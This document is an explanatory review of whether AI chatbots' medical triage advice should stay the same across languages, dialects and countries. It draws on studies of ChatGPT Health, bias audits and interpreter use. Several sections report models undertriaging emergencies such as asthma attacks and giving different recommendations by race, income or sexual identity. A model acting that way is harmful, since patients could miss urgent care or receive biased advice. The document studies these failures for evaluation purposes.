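# Consistency of medical triage advice across languages and dialects

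## Triage and what it means for advice to be consistent

Triage means sorting patients by how soon and where they need care. Emergency departments triage patients on arrival because more people come than the staff can see at once. People now also type their symptoms into AI chatbots. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) point out that the reply often works as a triage decision, whether or not anyone asked for one. The reply tells the reader how urgent the problem is and what to do next.

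People seeking triage advice write in Spanish, Hindi, Hindi typed with English letters, a regional dialect or a nurse's shorthand. To judge whether the same illness gets the same advice however the patient describes it, and whether it should, we need to know what a triage answer contains and how often triage goes wrong when everyone speaks English.

### The scales

More than 70% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale from 1998, according to Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*. *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage* gives the levels roughly as follows:

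- Level 1: the patient needs a life-saving intervention immediately.
- Level 2: the patient is at high risk of getting worse, or shows signs of a severe condition.
- Level 3: the patient is stable but will need several resources.
- Level 4: the patient will need one resource.
- Level 5: the patient will need nothing beyond the consultation.

A "resource" is a type of test or treatment, such as blood work, an X-ray or intravenous fluids. Three different blood tests count as one resource. Levels 1 and 2 depend on danger, while levels 3 to 5 depend on a nurse's forecast of how many resources the patient will need. Other countries use different systems, such as the Netherlands Triage Standard, which has six levels, from U0 (resuscitation) to U5 (no risk of harm, next working day). *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization* compares the Dutch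 system with the ESI.

Someone at home with a phone must instead decide whether to go anywhere at all. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-level scale for this decision. A means staying home and keeping watch, B means seeing a doctor in the coming weeks, C means seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and D means going to the emergency department now. No formula converts an ESI level into one of these letters, because the ESI ranks people who have already arrived at the emergency department.

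Undertriage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and overtriage means rating it as more urgent. Undertriage can delay or prevent life-saving treatment. Overtriage mostly wastes care, but it also adds to crowding, and Sax and colleagues cite evidence that crowding worsens outcomes. The two errors trade off against each other. Among the 15 chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested, those that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases. A chatbot that sent everybody to hospital would never undertriage anyone and would be perfectly consistent in every language, but it would be undesirable because it would overtriage everyone who didn't need hospital care.

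### What can stay the same and what can change

A triage answer has five parts that can vary separately: how severe the model rates the problem, how soon the patient should act, where the patient should go, local details such as phone numbers, and wording. For example, a patient might have repeated brief spells of numbness in one arm. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement lists this as a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a short interruption of blood flow to part of the brain that can precede a stroke, and accepts either C or D as correct. Suppose the patient asks once in English and once in Spanish and gets these two invented replies.

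| Part | Reply in English | Reply in Spanish | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Possible TIA, a warning of stroke | Possible TIA, a warning of stroke | Yes |
| Urgency | Within 24 hours (C) | Now (D) | No |
| Destination | Your own doctor | Emergency department | No |
| Local details | Call 911 if it comes back | Call 112 if it comes back | No |
| Wording | Short, says "mini-stroke" | Formal, gives the medical term | No |

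The difference in wording is probably harmless. Giving a different phone number is right if the Spanish speaker is in Madrid but wrong if she is in Texas. The differences in urgency and destination are worrying because a patient who follows one reply goes to the hospital tonight, while a patient who follows the other may wait until morning.

An ordinary accuracy score would miss this because both C and D count as correct. The benchmark has 60 test cases, and 24 of them accept either answer, so a model could give D to every English speaker and C to every Spanish speaker in those cases without losing a point. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health feature, gave an accepted answer in 99.5% of its responses to those 24 cases and chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time.

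The patient's side of the exchange varies too, and in more ways than language. Here is one complaint, a numb arm for ten minutes that is fine now, in five forms:

- Another language, here Spanish: "Se me durmió el brazo diez minutos, pero ya estoy bien." (Literally, the arm "fell asleep".)
- A dialect, meaning a regional or social variety of a language, here Yorkshire English: "Me arm went dead for ten minutes but it's reet now."
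- A register, meaning a way of speaking that belongs to a situation, here a clinician's note: "Transient arm numbness, 10 min, resolved."
- Code-switching, or mixing two languages in one message, here Hindi and English: "मेरा arm दस minute के लिए numb हो गया था, अब ठीक है।"
- Romanized text, in Latin letters instead of the language's usual script, here Hindi: "Mera haath das minute ke liye sunn ho gaya tha, ab theek hai."

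These messages differ slightly in meaning. *Haath* can mean hand or arm, and a literal-minded reader could misunderstand an arm that "went dead". Anyone testing a model on "the same case" in several forms has to decide how much such variation to allow.

### Consistency, accuracy and the noise floor

Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer to the same content in different languages, whether or not that answer is right. Accuracy is a poor guide to it. For example, a model could answer 100 cases, each with a single correct answer, and get 80 right in English and 80 right in Spanish. Its English and Spanish answers would differ on 40 cases if the errors fell on different patients, but on none if the same 20 patients got the same wrong answer in both languages. In general, with error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, the disagreement rate can be anywhere from |*e*₁ −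 *e*₂| to *e*₁ + *e*₂ (or 100%, if that is smaller).

A model's triage can change between runs even when the language and the overall score stay the same. In *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, an older test, ChatGPT sorted the same 150 messages into three urgency classes twice and got 140 right each time. But it got 46 of the 50 emergencies right in the first round and 49 in the second, while the number of non-urgent messages it got right fell from 49 to 46. So it must have classified at least six messages differently in the second round.

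The noise floor is how often a model's advice changes when the same input is run again. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, measured it in July 2026 on the ordinary web versions of three chatbots. They asked each one 150 questions about breathing problems, then repeated the questions in new conversations about ten days later. Physicians judged that the two replies would lead a patient to do the same thing in 94.0% of pairs for ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% for Grok 4.1. Some of the differences may come from product updates made between the two rounds, which users can't see. Xiao and colleagues note that both answers in a consistent pair can be unsafe.

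About 15% of Grok 4.1's answers changed in a way that mattered when the same question was repeated. Finding 15% disagreement between its English and Spanish advice would therefore not be evidence of a language effect. An audit has to rerun the identical message as well as test the translated one.

The floor also depends on the set-up. Weilnhammer and colleagues sent each message to the underlying models three times, with the randomness set low, and had them choose from four urgency levels. The agreement statistic was 0.971, where 1 is perfect. People using a chatbot on their phones get free-form prose and can't control the randomness, so Xiao and colleagues' figures are probably a better guide to what patients see.

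### How often human triage goes wrong

Human triage is imperfect, so chatbots don't have to be perfect to match it. Sax and colleagues examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large health system, between 2016 and 2020. They compared each patient's ESI level on arrival with the care the patient later received. They counted a level 3 patient who later needed a critical intervention as undertriaged, and a level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two resources as overtriaged.

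By that standard, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits, rating 3.3% as less urgent than they were and 28.9% as more urgent. Only 65.9% of patients who needed critical interventions had been assigned level 1 or 2. The undertriaged patients included some with strokes who needed clot-dissolving drugs but had been assigned level 4.

This method judges nurses harshly because it assumes that every patient's exact needs were knowable at the door. A patient who unexpectedly got worse an hour later can count against the nurse who saw them looking fine. Sax and colleagues classed only about a third of the undertriage as clinically meaningful, and they studied version 4 of the ESI, which version 5 replaced in 2023. Still, human triage is not consistent enough to serve as a fixed standard for judging machines. Rates of undertriage differed threefold between hospitals using the same scale, and Black patients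 had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients after adjustment. Patients whose primary language was not English had a slightly lower risk than English speakers.

### How ChatGPT Health did in English

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues began testing it two days later. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with test results and examination findings as well, which made 60 vignettes (short written cases). Three physicians set the correct triage level for each vignette, allowing two neighbouring levels for half of them. The team then ran every vignette in 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race, the patient's sex, any obstacle to getting care, and whether there was an "anchoring" statement such as "My friend said it's nothing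 serious". This method is called a counterfactual audit, which changes one feature while keeping the clinical facts fixed to see whether the answer changes.

On the vignettes with a single correct level, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends:

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Undertriaged | Overtriaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
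| B: within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The widely reported 51.6% undertriage rate comes from 33 of 64 responses, which covered only two conditions: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33. In an additional test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses undertriaged the patient. The study therefore shows that the product missed one kind of asthma attack nearly every time, not that it misses half of all emergencies. When given only symptoms, it undertriaged the asthma patient in 15 of 16 variants, so its error was highly consistent across differences in race, sex and friendly remarks.

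Anchoring was the only factor with a statistically significant effect, and only on vignettes with two acceptable levels. On those vignettes, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses without an anchoring statement and in 32 of 240 with one. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were toward less urgent care, though some of the statements were falsely alarming rather than falsely reassuring. All but two of the 32 anchored shifts stayed within the acceptable range, so this is another change in advice that would barely affect an accuracy score. The team never reran an identical prompt, so the 8 unanchored shifts are the study's closest estimate of random variation. The effects of race and sex were not significant, but there were too few data to rule out meaningful ones.

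According to the British doctors' magazine Pulse, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. The objection has some merit, because the prompt demanded a single letter and told the model to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same 60 vignettes through six other models and varied the format. On the four emergency vignettes, undertriage was 17% with the original prompt. It rose to 50% when they rewrote the cases in a patient's voice and allowed free-form answers, and fell to 21% when they kept the patient's voice but demanded a letter.

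All of those free-form "misses" had been scored as C, and the advice was typically to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if a further sign appeared. The effect can also run the other way. On a separate asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 free-form answers but picked the emergency letter in only 4 of 25. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had earlier argued that natural conversation improves triage, but have since dropped that claim. Their results matter for comparisons between languages because if a model hedges more in Hindi than in English, a scorer could record more undertriage in Hindi even where the practical advice is much the same.

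AI tools did better in other retests. *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) applied the original benchmark to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite its emergency undertriage rate as 12.5% overall and 25% when the prompt gave only symptoms. In their own psychiatric test, chatbots undertriaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), and 763 of their 786 errors across all urgency levels were overtriage. Those chatbots did worst in the middle of the scale, whereas ChatGPT Health did worst at the two ends. In Xiao and colleagues' July test, undertriage of high-risk breathing problems ranged from 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 to 22% for Grok 4.1.

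So the English baseline for missed emergencies ranges from about 5% to about 50%, depending on the cases, the model and the answer format. Tidy vignettes may also overstate the models' accuracy. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes an experiment in which accuracy dropped dramatically once real people supplied the information. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the announcement of the ChatGPT Health study, lists patients who don't write in English as a subject for future research.

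## The case for the same advice in every language

The consistency position is the view that the language of a medical question should not change the content of the answer. In a sensible version for triage, advice about severity, urgency and where to seek care should stay the same, while phone numbers and wording can vary. If a chatbot tells an English speaker in Houston with a numb arm to go to hospital now, it should tell her Spanish-speaking neighbour the same, in whatever Spanish sounds natural.

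### Who holds this view

Most people who hold that triage advice should be the same in every language have assumed it in their work rather than argued for it. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, reviewed multilingual medical benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that researchers usually make them by translating an existing set together with its answer key, so a model that changes its answer between languages loses a point. MedExpQA and CasiMedicos extend a Spanish medical licensing exam into four languages and keep the Spanish doctors' answers as correct in all of them, without consulting doctors from other countries. JMedBench uses English answers as the correct ones for Japanese.

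Developers of multilingual medical tests translate existing questions mainly because such questions are scarce in most languages and translation is the easiest way to get more. This explains why they translate but doesn't justify it. The developers of Apollo, a family of multilingual medical models, built their Hindi and Arabic tests by translating English questions, and they come closer to a justification. They suggest, in a passage that Bui and colleagues quote, that medical knowledge may be "language-neutral to a significant extent", which is why they expect training in several languages to work.

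The Apollo team concedes, however, that multilingual training may weaken what is specific to local medicine. For their other four languages, they used native materials because local medical knowledge can complement mainstream knowledge. So the language-neutrality hypothesis, as its best-known proponents state it, is that medical knowledge is language-neutral only to a degree. Since the hypothesis is about knowledge, the case for identical advice needs further argument.

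### From the illness to the advice

A blocked artery damages the heart just as fast in a Hindi speaker as in an English speaker. How soon someone needs care depends on what is wrong, how quickly it will do harm and what help is within reach. Translating the patient's message changes none of these, so the advice should be just as urgent in either language.

One objection is that language is evidence about the patient. A message about fever written in Swahili is more likely to come from somewhere with malaria than the same message in Danish. A model given only the symptoms *s* and the language *l* should therefore estimate P(disease | *s*, *l*), which differs from P(disease | *s*) if the language carries extra information about the disease, as it often does.

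But language is a poor substitute for the facts that matter. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish could come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. A model assessing the risk of malaria should ask where the patient has been, and it should ask English speakers too, since some of them have recently been to Kenya. Once the message states the location and travel history, its language should add almost no information. This seems right, but it limits the claim to messages that state the relevant facts, and many real messages don't.

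Another argument is that a triage error can do much more harm than an awkward phrase usually does. The XLingHealth team says it compares answers in other languages with English ones because in healthcare "incorrect or incomplete information can have life-threatening consequences". For example, *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that patients whose hearts are not getting enough blood do worse when evaluation and treatment are delayed. If, for illustration, a missed emergency is 10,000 times as bad as an awkward phrase, then letting the advice vary to make every reply sound more natural is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than one extra missed emergency per 10,000 replies.

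Taken alone, this comparison of harms supports caution, since a chatbot can give consistent advice and still miss the same emergencies in every language. Awkward wording can also cause a missed emergency if the patient misreads the advice or doesn't take it seriously. The comparison therefore supports setting the urgency at the same safe level in every language and then working hard on the wording.

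### Testing in one language

Consistency would also make safety testing much cheaper. Physicians have to decide the right answer to every test case, and few developers will pay them to do so in forty languages. If a model gave consistent advice across languages, a developer who had tested it only in English would have some reason to think the results apply to the others.

Suppose the model undertriages a fraction *e* of emergencies in English, and its Hindi advice differs from its English advice on a fraction *d* of the same emergencies. Every emergency it undertriages in Hindi is either one it also undertriages in English or one where its advice differs, so its undertriage rate in Hindi can't exceed *e* + *d*. For example, if it undertriages 5% of emergencies in English and gives different advice in Hindi on 3%, it undertriages at most 8% in Hindi. If nobody has measured *d*, the English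 rate doesn't put an upper limit on the Hindi rate.

Measuring *d* requires good translations but no new medical judgments, so this is probably the most useful of the arguments for a developer. However, the guarantee covers only the translated test cases, and real Hindi speakers may describe their symptoms in ways that no translator of an English vignette would think of. If *d* is 30%, the bound is also too loose to be reassuring.

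### Equal need, equal treatment

Two people who are equally ill have an equal claim on care, so speaking Spanish shouldn't put a patient further back in the queue. US law already holds hospitals to a similar standard. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Greenky, Levine and colleagues explain in *A Reversed Trend* (2019) that a hospital taking Medicare or Medicaid money may break the law if patients with limited English can't benefit equally.

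Fairness researchers test the same principle within a single language. In counterfactual audits, they change details such as race or income and treat any change in the answer as bias. Omar, Soffer and colleagues did this in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Nature Medicine, April 2025). They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's announcement of the study, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

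The team compared each answer with a baseline from physicians and with the model's own answer when the case gave no background. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports the main results:

- The models sent patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation more often.
- For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as the clinical facts warranted.
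- They recommended CT and MRI scans significantly more often for high-income patients, while patients with low or middle incomes often got basic tests or none.

These differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Perhaps unexpectedly, the models often recommended more care for disadvantaged groups, which can still harm people through unnecessary invasive procedures or psychiatric evaluations. Telling the model to avoid bias is only a partial fix. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, a model that is now well out of date.

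Bias of this kind varies a lot between models. In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) took real emergency records, labelled each patient with every combination of two sexes and six racial categories, and asked seven models for a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. With a plain prompt, Claude 3 Haiku averaged 2.78 for White men and 2.17 for Native Hawaiian women, a gap of more than half a level between patients with identical symptoms. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged between 2.81 and 2.90 for all 12 groups, and neither sex nor race had a significant effect. So in early 2025 a model could already give nearly the same triage levels across groups, at least for these labels.

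An argument about race doesn't automatically apply to language. A clinician can easily confirm that adding the word "Black" leaves the rest of a case unchanged, but translation replaces every word, so a change in the advice might come from a change in meaning. The cause matters to the developer who has to fix the problem, but the patient gets worse advice either way. Even within one language, a changed answer isn't always biased, because some labels are relevant to triage. For example, "stay home and keep watch" is bad advice for someone without a home.

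### How people do it with interpreters

Hospitals were triaging patients across language barriers long before chatbots were, with mixed results. The most reassuring evidence comes from Greenky and colleagues' study of 152,945 children who visited three Atlanta emergency departments in 2016. An interpreter was requested for about 12% of them. After adjustment, visits with and without a request differed in length by 1.2 minutes, and those with a request had 6% higher odds of admission or transfer. A high-urgency triage score also predicted admission about equally well in both groups.

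Things had looked worse in 2004, when one of the same hospitals was more likely to give children a high-urgency score if their families spoke limited English. Greenky and colleagues attribute much of the change to national communication standards from 2010, which stress the use of qualified interpreters. The hospitals went from 4 Spanish interpreters in 2003 to 37 interpreters. Their explanation is plausible, but the study didn't compare these hospitals with any that hadn't hired interpreters.

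The Atlanta study is weak evidence about undertriage. It recorded a triage problem only when staff raised a child's urgency during the visit, which happened in 0.3% of visits in both groups. This measure would have missed most of the errors that Sax and colleagues found by checking adults' later care.

Newer pediatric studies that judge triage by the care children later received do find a gap between language groups. Berkowitz, McCollum and Chamberlain (2025), in *Race, ethnicity, and language association with Undertriage in Pediatric emergency medicine*, counted a child as undertriaged if a nurse had assigned ESI level 4 or 5 and the hospital then admitted the child or gave oxygen or nebulized or intravenous drugs. The adjusted odds of undertriage were 1.6 times as high for families who preferred Spanish as for those who preferred English, and 1.5 times as high for those who preferred other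 languages. Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, studied 74,564 visits for behavioural health problems in 15 emergency departments. Nurses undertriaged 10.4% of visits by children who preferred Spanish and 8.3% by those who preferred English, and the gap remained after adjustment (odds ratio 1.31).

The evidence for adults is less clear. In 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments, Joseph and colleagues found that nurses gave people with chest pain an average ESI level of 2.62 if their primary language wasn't English and 2.59 if it was. That difference is tiny, and they didn't adjust it for age. But doctors did 18% more work, by a billing measure of effort, for the chest pain patients whose primary language wasn't English. Sax and colleagues, by contrast, found slightly less undertriage in this group.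 *Language Equity for Pediatric Patients in the Emergency Department* (2026) lists undertriage among the disparities that research has "consistently shown", which is too strong given the Atlanta findings.

Access to interpreters might explain some of the conflict. In Atlanta, 83.3% of patients with a primary language other than English had a recorded request for an interpreter. At a Canadian hospital, staff used the telephone interpreting service in 118 of 37,500 visits by patients with limited English (Jimal, Chaplin and Walker, 2022, *Interpretation Services in a Canadian Emergency Department*). But none of these studies tested whether interpreters caused the difference in triage.

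Some of the difference may also come from how studies measure undertriage. Joseph and colleagues suggest that rushed nurses skip the interpreter and miss details, and that doctors who can't get a full history order extra tests to compensate. Suppose a nurse correctly puts a Spanish speaker at level 4, and an uncertain doctor then orders blood work and a scan that an English speaker wouldn't have needed. A study that judges triage by the number of resources used would count this as undertriage. Hoffmann and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results.

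Still, these researchers all treat a language gap in triage as a problem for hospitals to fix, as supporters of consistent advice do. None of them defends it as a fitting response to the patient's culture.

### Whether the English answer is right

The main objection to the consistency position is that an answer can match the English one and still be wrong. Bui and colleagues complain that researchers have assumed consistency rather than proved it, and that nobody has settled which language's answer is best, if any is. If ChatGPT Health had repeated its asthma mistake in forty languages, its advice would have been consistent but still wrong. A model that is right in Hindi and wrong in English can also lose points on a benchmark that uses English answers as its key.

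A defender of consistency can use patient outcomes rather than English as the standard, because triage is partly a prediction about what will happen to the patient. If a chatbot tells someone to wait until next week and that person needs emergency surgery tonight, the advice was wrong in any language. Sax and colleagues checked nurses this way, and one of the datasets that Lee and colleagues used consists of Korean hospital records for which three experts had reassessed the urgency in hindsight. With a standard like that, an auditor can score each language separately, and the developer can correct the English advice where it is wrong.

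This is a good reply, but it is hard to put into practice. Later care partly reflects doctors' habits, as the extra tests for non-English speakers suggest. Deaths are less open to dispute, but they are rare enough that Joseph and colleagues didn't examine them. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice to stay at home may leave no hospital record, and an invented vignette has no outcome, only an answer that a panel of physicians agreed on.

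Outcomes are also most informative for urgent cases, since whether a patient was having a stroke doesn't depend on national custom. It is much harder to use outcomes to settle whether someone with a mild, lingering cough should see a doctor in the coming weeks or wait, because most such patients recover whatever the advice, and doctors in different countries could reasonably disagree about it.

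## The case for fitting advice to the patient's country and culture

The adaptation position is the view that correct medical answers may differ with the country and culture a language belongs to. Its supporters accept that a disease is equally serious in any language, but they argue that good advice also depends on which diseases are common nearby, what care the patient can reach and afford, what the country's doctors recommend and what the patient is willing to do. "Medicine isn't practiced in a vacuum," Charles Nimo, who studies cultural bias in medical models, told the news site Global Atlanta.

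The strongest part of the argument is that identical advice is not neutral. A chatbot that gives everybody the same answer has to base it on some country's medicine, usually that of the US or Western Europe, because most of its training text comes from there. For example, if it tells a woman in rural Kenya to see her primary care doctor this week, it is giving her advice suited to a patient in Ohio. On this view, people who want chatbots to give the same advice in every language are in practice asking for American advice for everyone.

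### How the same evidence leads to different guidelines

Medical guidelines can differ between countries even when the science is not in dispute, as they do for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Bui and colleagues compare the US guideline with the one for German-speaking countries. Both are meant to identify patients whose fracture risk is high enough to treat. American doctors combine bone density with FRAX, a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while doctors in the German-speaking countries use a tool that includes bone density, age, sex and about 50 other variables. A patient near the treatment threshold could plausibly be prescribed a drug under one guideline but not the other, although Bui and colleagues call the differences subtle rather than fundamental.

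Advice on bowel cancer screening differs more visibly. The American Cancer Society's 2018 guideline starts screening at 45, and the Canadian task force's 2016 guideline starts it at 50. Zeng, Steinke and colleagues (2025), in *Dr. LLM Will See You Now*, explain that guideline panels weigh the evidence alongside patients' values, cost, fairness and feasibility, which vary by region.

National differences should matter most for screening, prevention and mild complaints, and least for emergencies, as a simple model shows. Suppose a test has a benefit *b* for a patient who has the disease and a burden *c* for everyone who takes it, counting money, staff time and side effects. If the patient has the disease with probability *p*, the test is worth doing when *pb* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*b*. Two countries can agree on *p* and *b* but have different thresholds because *c* differs. With *b* = 1,000,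 and *c* = 1 in one country and 5 in the other, the thresholds are 0.1% and 0.5%. A patient with a 0.3% risk gets the test only in the first country, while a patient with a 20% risk gets it in both.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could follow these national differences. In April 2025, they queried ChatGPT-4.5 from Canada, Italy, Romania and the UK, using 54 cases about bowel cancer screening and follow-up. That model is now well out of date. They graded the answers against each country's guidelines, or against surgeons' judgment where Italy and Romania had no detailed ones. In English, the model was fully correct in 63.0% of cases in Italy, 55.6% in the UK, 50.0% in Canada and 40.7% in Romania.

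Switching to the local language barely changed the grades. All 54 cases got the same grade in Romanian as in English, and one case out of 54 got a better grade in Italian. These numbers are rough, because two different answers can earn the same grade and the countries had different graders. Still, they suggest that the model had trouble with national guidelines rather than with Italian or Romanian.

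### Good local answers that score badly

If correct answers vary by country, a benchmark written for one country will penalize good answers for another. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, is a good place to check for this problem. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with criteria worth between -10 and 10 points each, and a model grades each answer against them.

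Dey, Manvi S and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, tried it on Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that gives advice on sexual and reproductive health to women from an underserved community in Mumbai. They gave the chatbot 330 HealthBench questions, of which it answered 244. The scores were consistently low, even though local healthcare providers had rated several of the answers highly. Two reviewers then read the answers and picked out seven cases:

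| Question | Myna Bolo's answer | What the rubric required |
|---|---|---|
| Is breastfeeding in public legal? | No law against it in India; a shawl gives privacy | Mention of US legal protection |
| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | Low-mercury fish sold in India, such as rohu and katla | A list of high-mercury fish to avoid, such as king mackerel and tilefish |
| What does an IUD cost? | Free in government hospitals | US insurance cover and dollar prices |
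| What does IVF cost? | A price range in rupees | Prices for America, the UK, Europe, Asia and Africa |
| Depressed two weeks after giving birth, wants medicine | Home remedies; see a doctor if the feelings don't go away | Examples of prescription antidepressants |
| Period almost two weeks late | Common causes; take a test "if there's a chance" | A pregnancy test if sexually active |
| "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" | Reads 48 as hours | Reads 48 as the woman's age |

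The breastfeeding and cost cases make the point well, because the American price of an IUD doesn't help a woman in India. But the questions didn't name a country. A general chatbot that knows nothing about the user might reasonably cover several regions, whereas Myna Bolo can assume Mumbai because it serves women there. The "48" case is an ambiguity unrelated to India that a follow-up question would settle. Dey and colleagues don't report how many of the 244 answers the rubrics marked down unfairly, and the two reviewers were co-authors. They also assessed only English answers, so they found a mismatch between countries, not languages.

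In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) used a model to sort HealthBench's scenarios and scoring criteria by how well they fit Japanese medicine. The model classified 82.1% of the scenarios as directly usable in Japan, but only 39.1% of the criteria. What counts as a good answer seems to vary more between countries than the problems people ask about do.

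A follow-up study, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), used physicians to adapt 79 of the consultations to Japan and compared the result with a plain machine translation of the originals. In one case, about acute chest pain, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119 for an ambulance, avoid driving and consult #7119, a Japanese triage phone line. The answer scored 0.84 out of 1 on the Japanese rubric but 0.51 on the translated one, which came from a Brazilian case and required Brazilian emergency numbers. When 18 models answered this case three times each, 48 of the 54 answers met the Japanese requirement and none met the Brazilian one.

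Across all 79 consultations, however, adapting the benchmark to Japan raised the average score by only 0.027. The gains were largest for prevention (0.051) and managing chronic disease (0.041), while scores on acute triage hardly changed, as the threshold model predicts. The sample is small, and some of the gains came from fixing mistakes in the original rubrics. Still, a chatbot's triage advice seems to need little adaptation for another country beyond correcting the phone numbers.

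### Herbal medicine in Africa

In *Africa Health Check*, Nimo, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that the treatment itself should sometimes change. They cite an estimate that about 80% of Africa's population relies on traditional herbal medicine for primary care. They collected more than 100 herbal remedies from ten African countries, keeping a remedy only if published research reported outcomes and safety comparable to those of an established Western treatment for the same condition.

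One test measured how likely three small medical models were to complete a sentence about a patient with a herbal remedy or with a Western treatment. The Cultural Bias Score is the share of prompts for which a model rates the Western treatment at least as likely as the herbal one, so 0.5 would be an even split. One model scored about 0.73 and the other two about 0.80. Since the two treatments were supposed to work equally well, Nimo and colleagues interpret these scores as a built-in preference for Western medicine.

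The other test was multiple choice, with two herbs and two Western drugs as the options and the herb used in the patient's country as the correct answer. When five models were given only the options, they picked the correct herb 25–39% of the time. When they were also given a description of the patient and the country, this rose to 48–52%. However, the question specified a traditional herbal plant, so choosing a herb was mostly following instructions. Among the answers that named a herb, only 50–58% were correct, where chance is 50%, so the models showed little knowledge of local medicine.

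Cultural cues can also do harm where they should make no difference. Rezaei and Shakeri (2026), in *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, added such cues to medical exam questions. A clinician confirmed that the cues did not change the correct answers, but the models' accuracy fell.

Nimo and colleagues concede that the herbal and Western treatments may not be equivalent in every scenario. This matters for their opening example, in which they prefer a reply about malaria in Nigeria because it includes bitter leaf, a popular local remedy. Because the most dangerous form of malaria can kill within days, a reply that offers bitter leaf as the treatment could be lethal. A good reply could still acknowledge the remedy while sending the patient for a test and antimalarial drugs.

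### What to say and how to say it

The two malaria replies differ in content (what the patient should do). A chatbot can also keep the content the same and adapt its delivery (how it explains the advice). An experiment in Bangalore shows how much delivery can achieve. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, studied three complaints for which Indian doctors often prescribe more than guidelines recommend: a cold (antibiotics), diarrhoea in a toddler (antidiarrhoeal medicine) and a tension headache (an injection).

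In the first experiment, 100 adults saw pairs of chatbot conversations about three complaints. Both conversations in a pair reached the same diagnosis, but one ended with the guideline treatment and the other with the customary one. 54% of people preferred the customary advice for at least two of the three complaints, which is not statistically different from an even split. People with less education favoured it much more. One participant was unimpressed by the advice to rest, saying "We can take rest by ourselves."

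Another 100 adults saw the same guideline treatment with a short note that mentioned the customary treatment and explained why it wasn't the best choice here. This time 85% preferred the guideline advice. The treatment hadn't changed, so the note probably made the difference, though any explanation might have worked as well as one about local practice. The participants were healthy people on one campus choosing between screenshots, and a feverish patient might behave differently.

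For triage, the experiment is most relevant to advice to stay home and monitor symptoms. One participant said that after using the guideline chatbot they would have to see another doctor for "some real treatment". If patients take reassurance as a refusal to help, they may go to a crowded clinic even when they have been correctly told to stay home. This is a good reason to adapt the explanation, but not the level of urgency.

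### Guessing the country from the language

Even if advice should fit the patient's country, it shouldn't necessarily change with the language, because a chatbot can't tell from Spanish alone whether the patient is in Madrid, Oaxaca or Buenos Aires. Mexico, the largest Spanish-speaking country, has about a quarter of the world's native Spanish speakers, and Spain has fewer than a tenth, so a chatbot that guesses the country from the language will usually be wrong.

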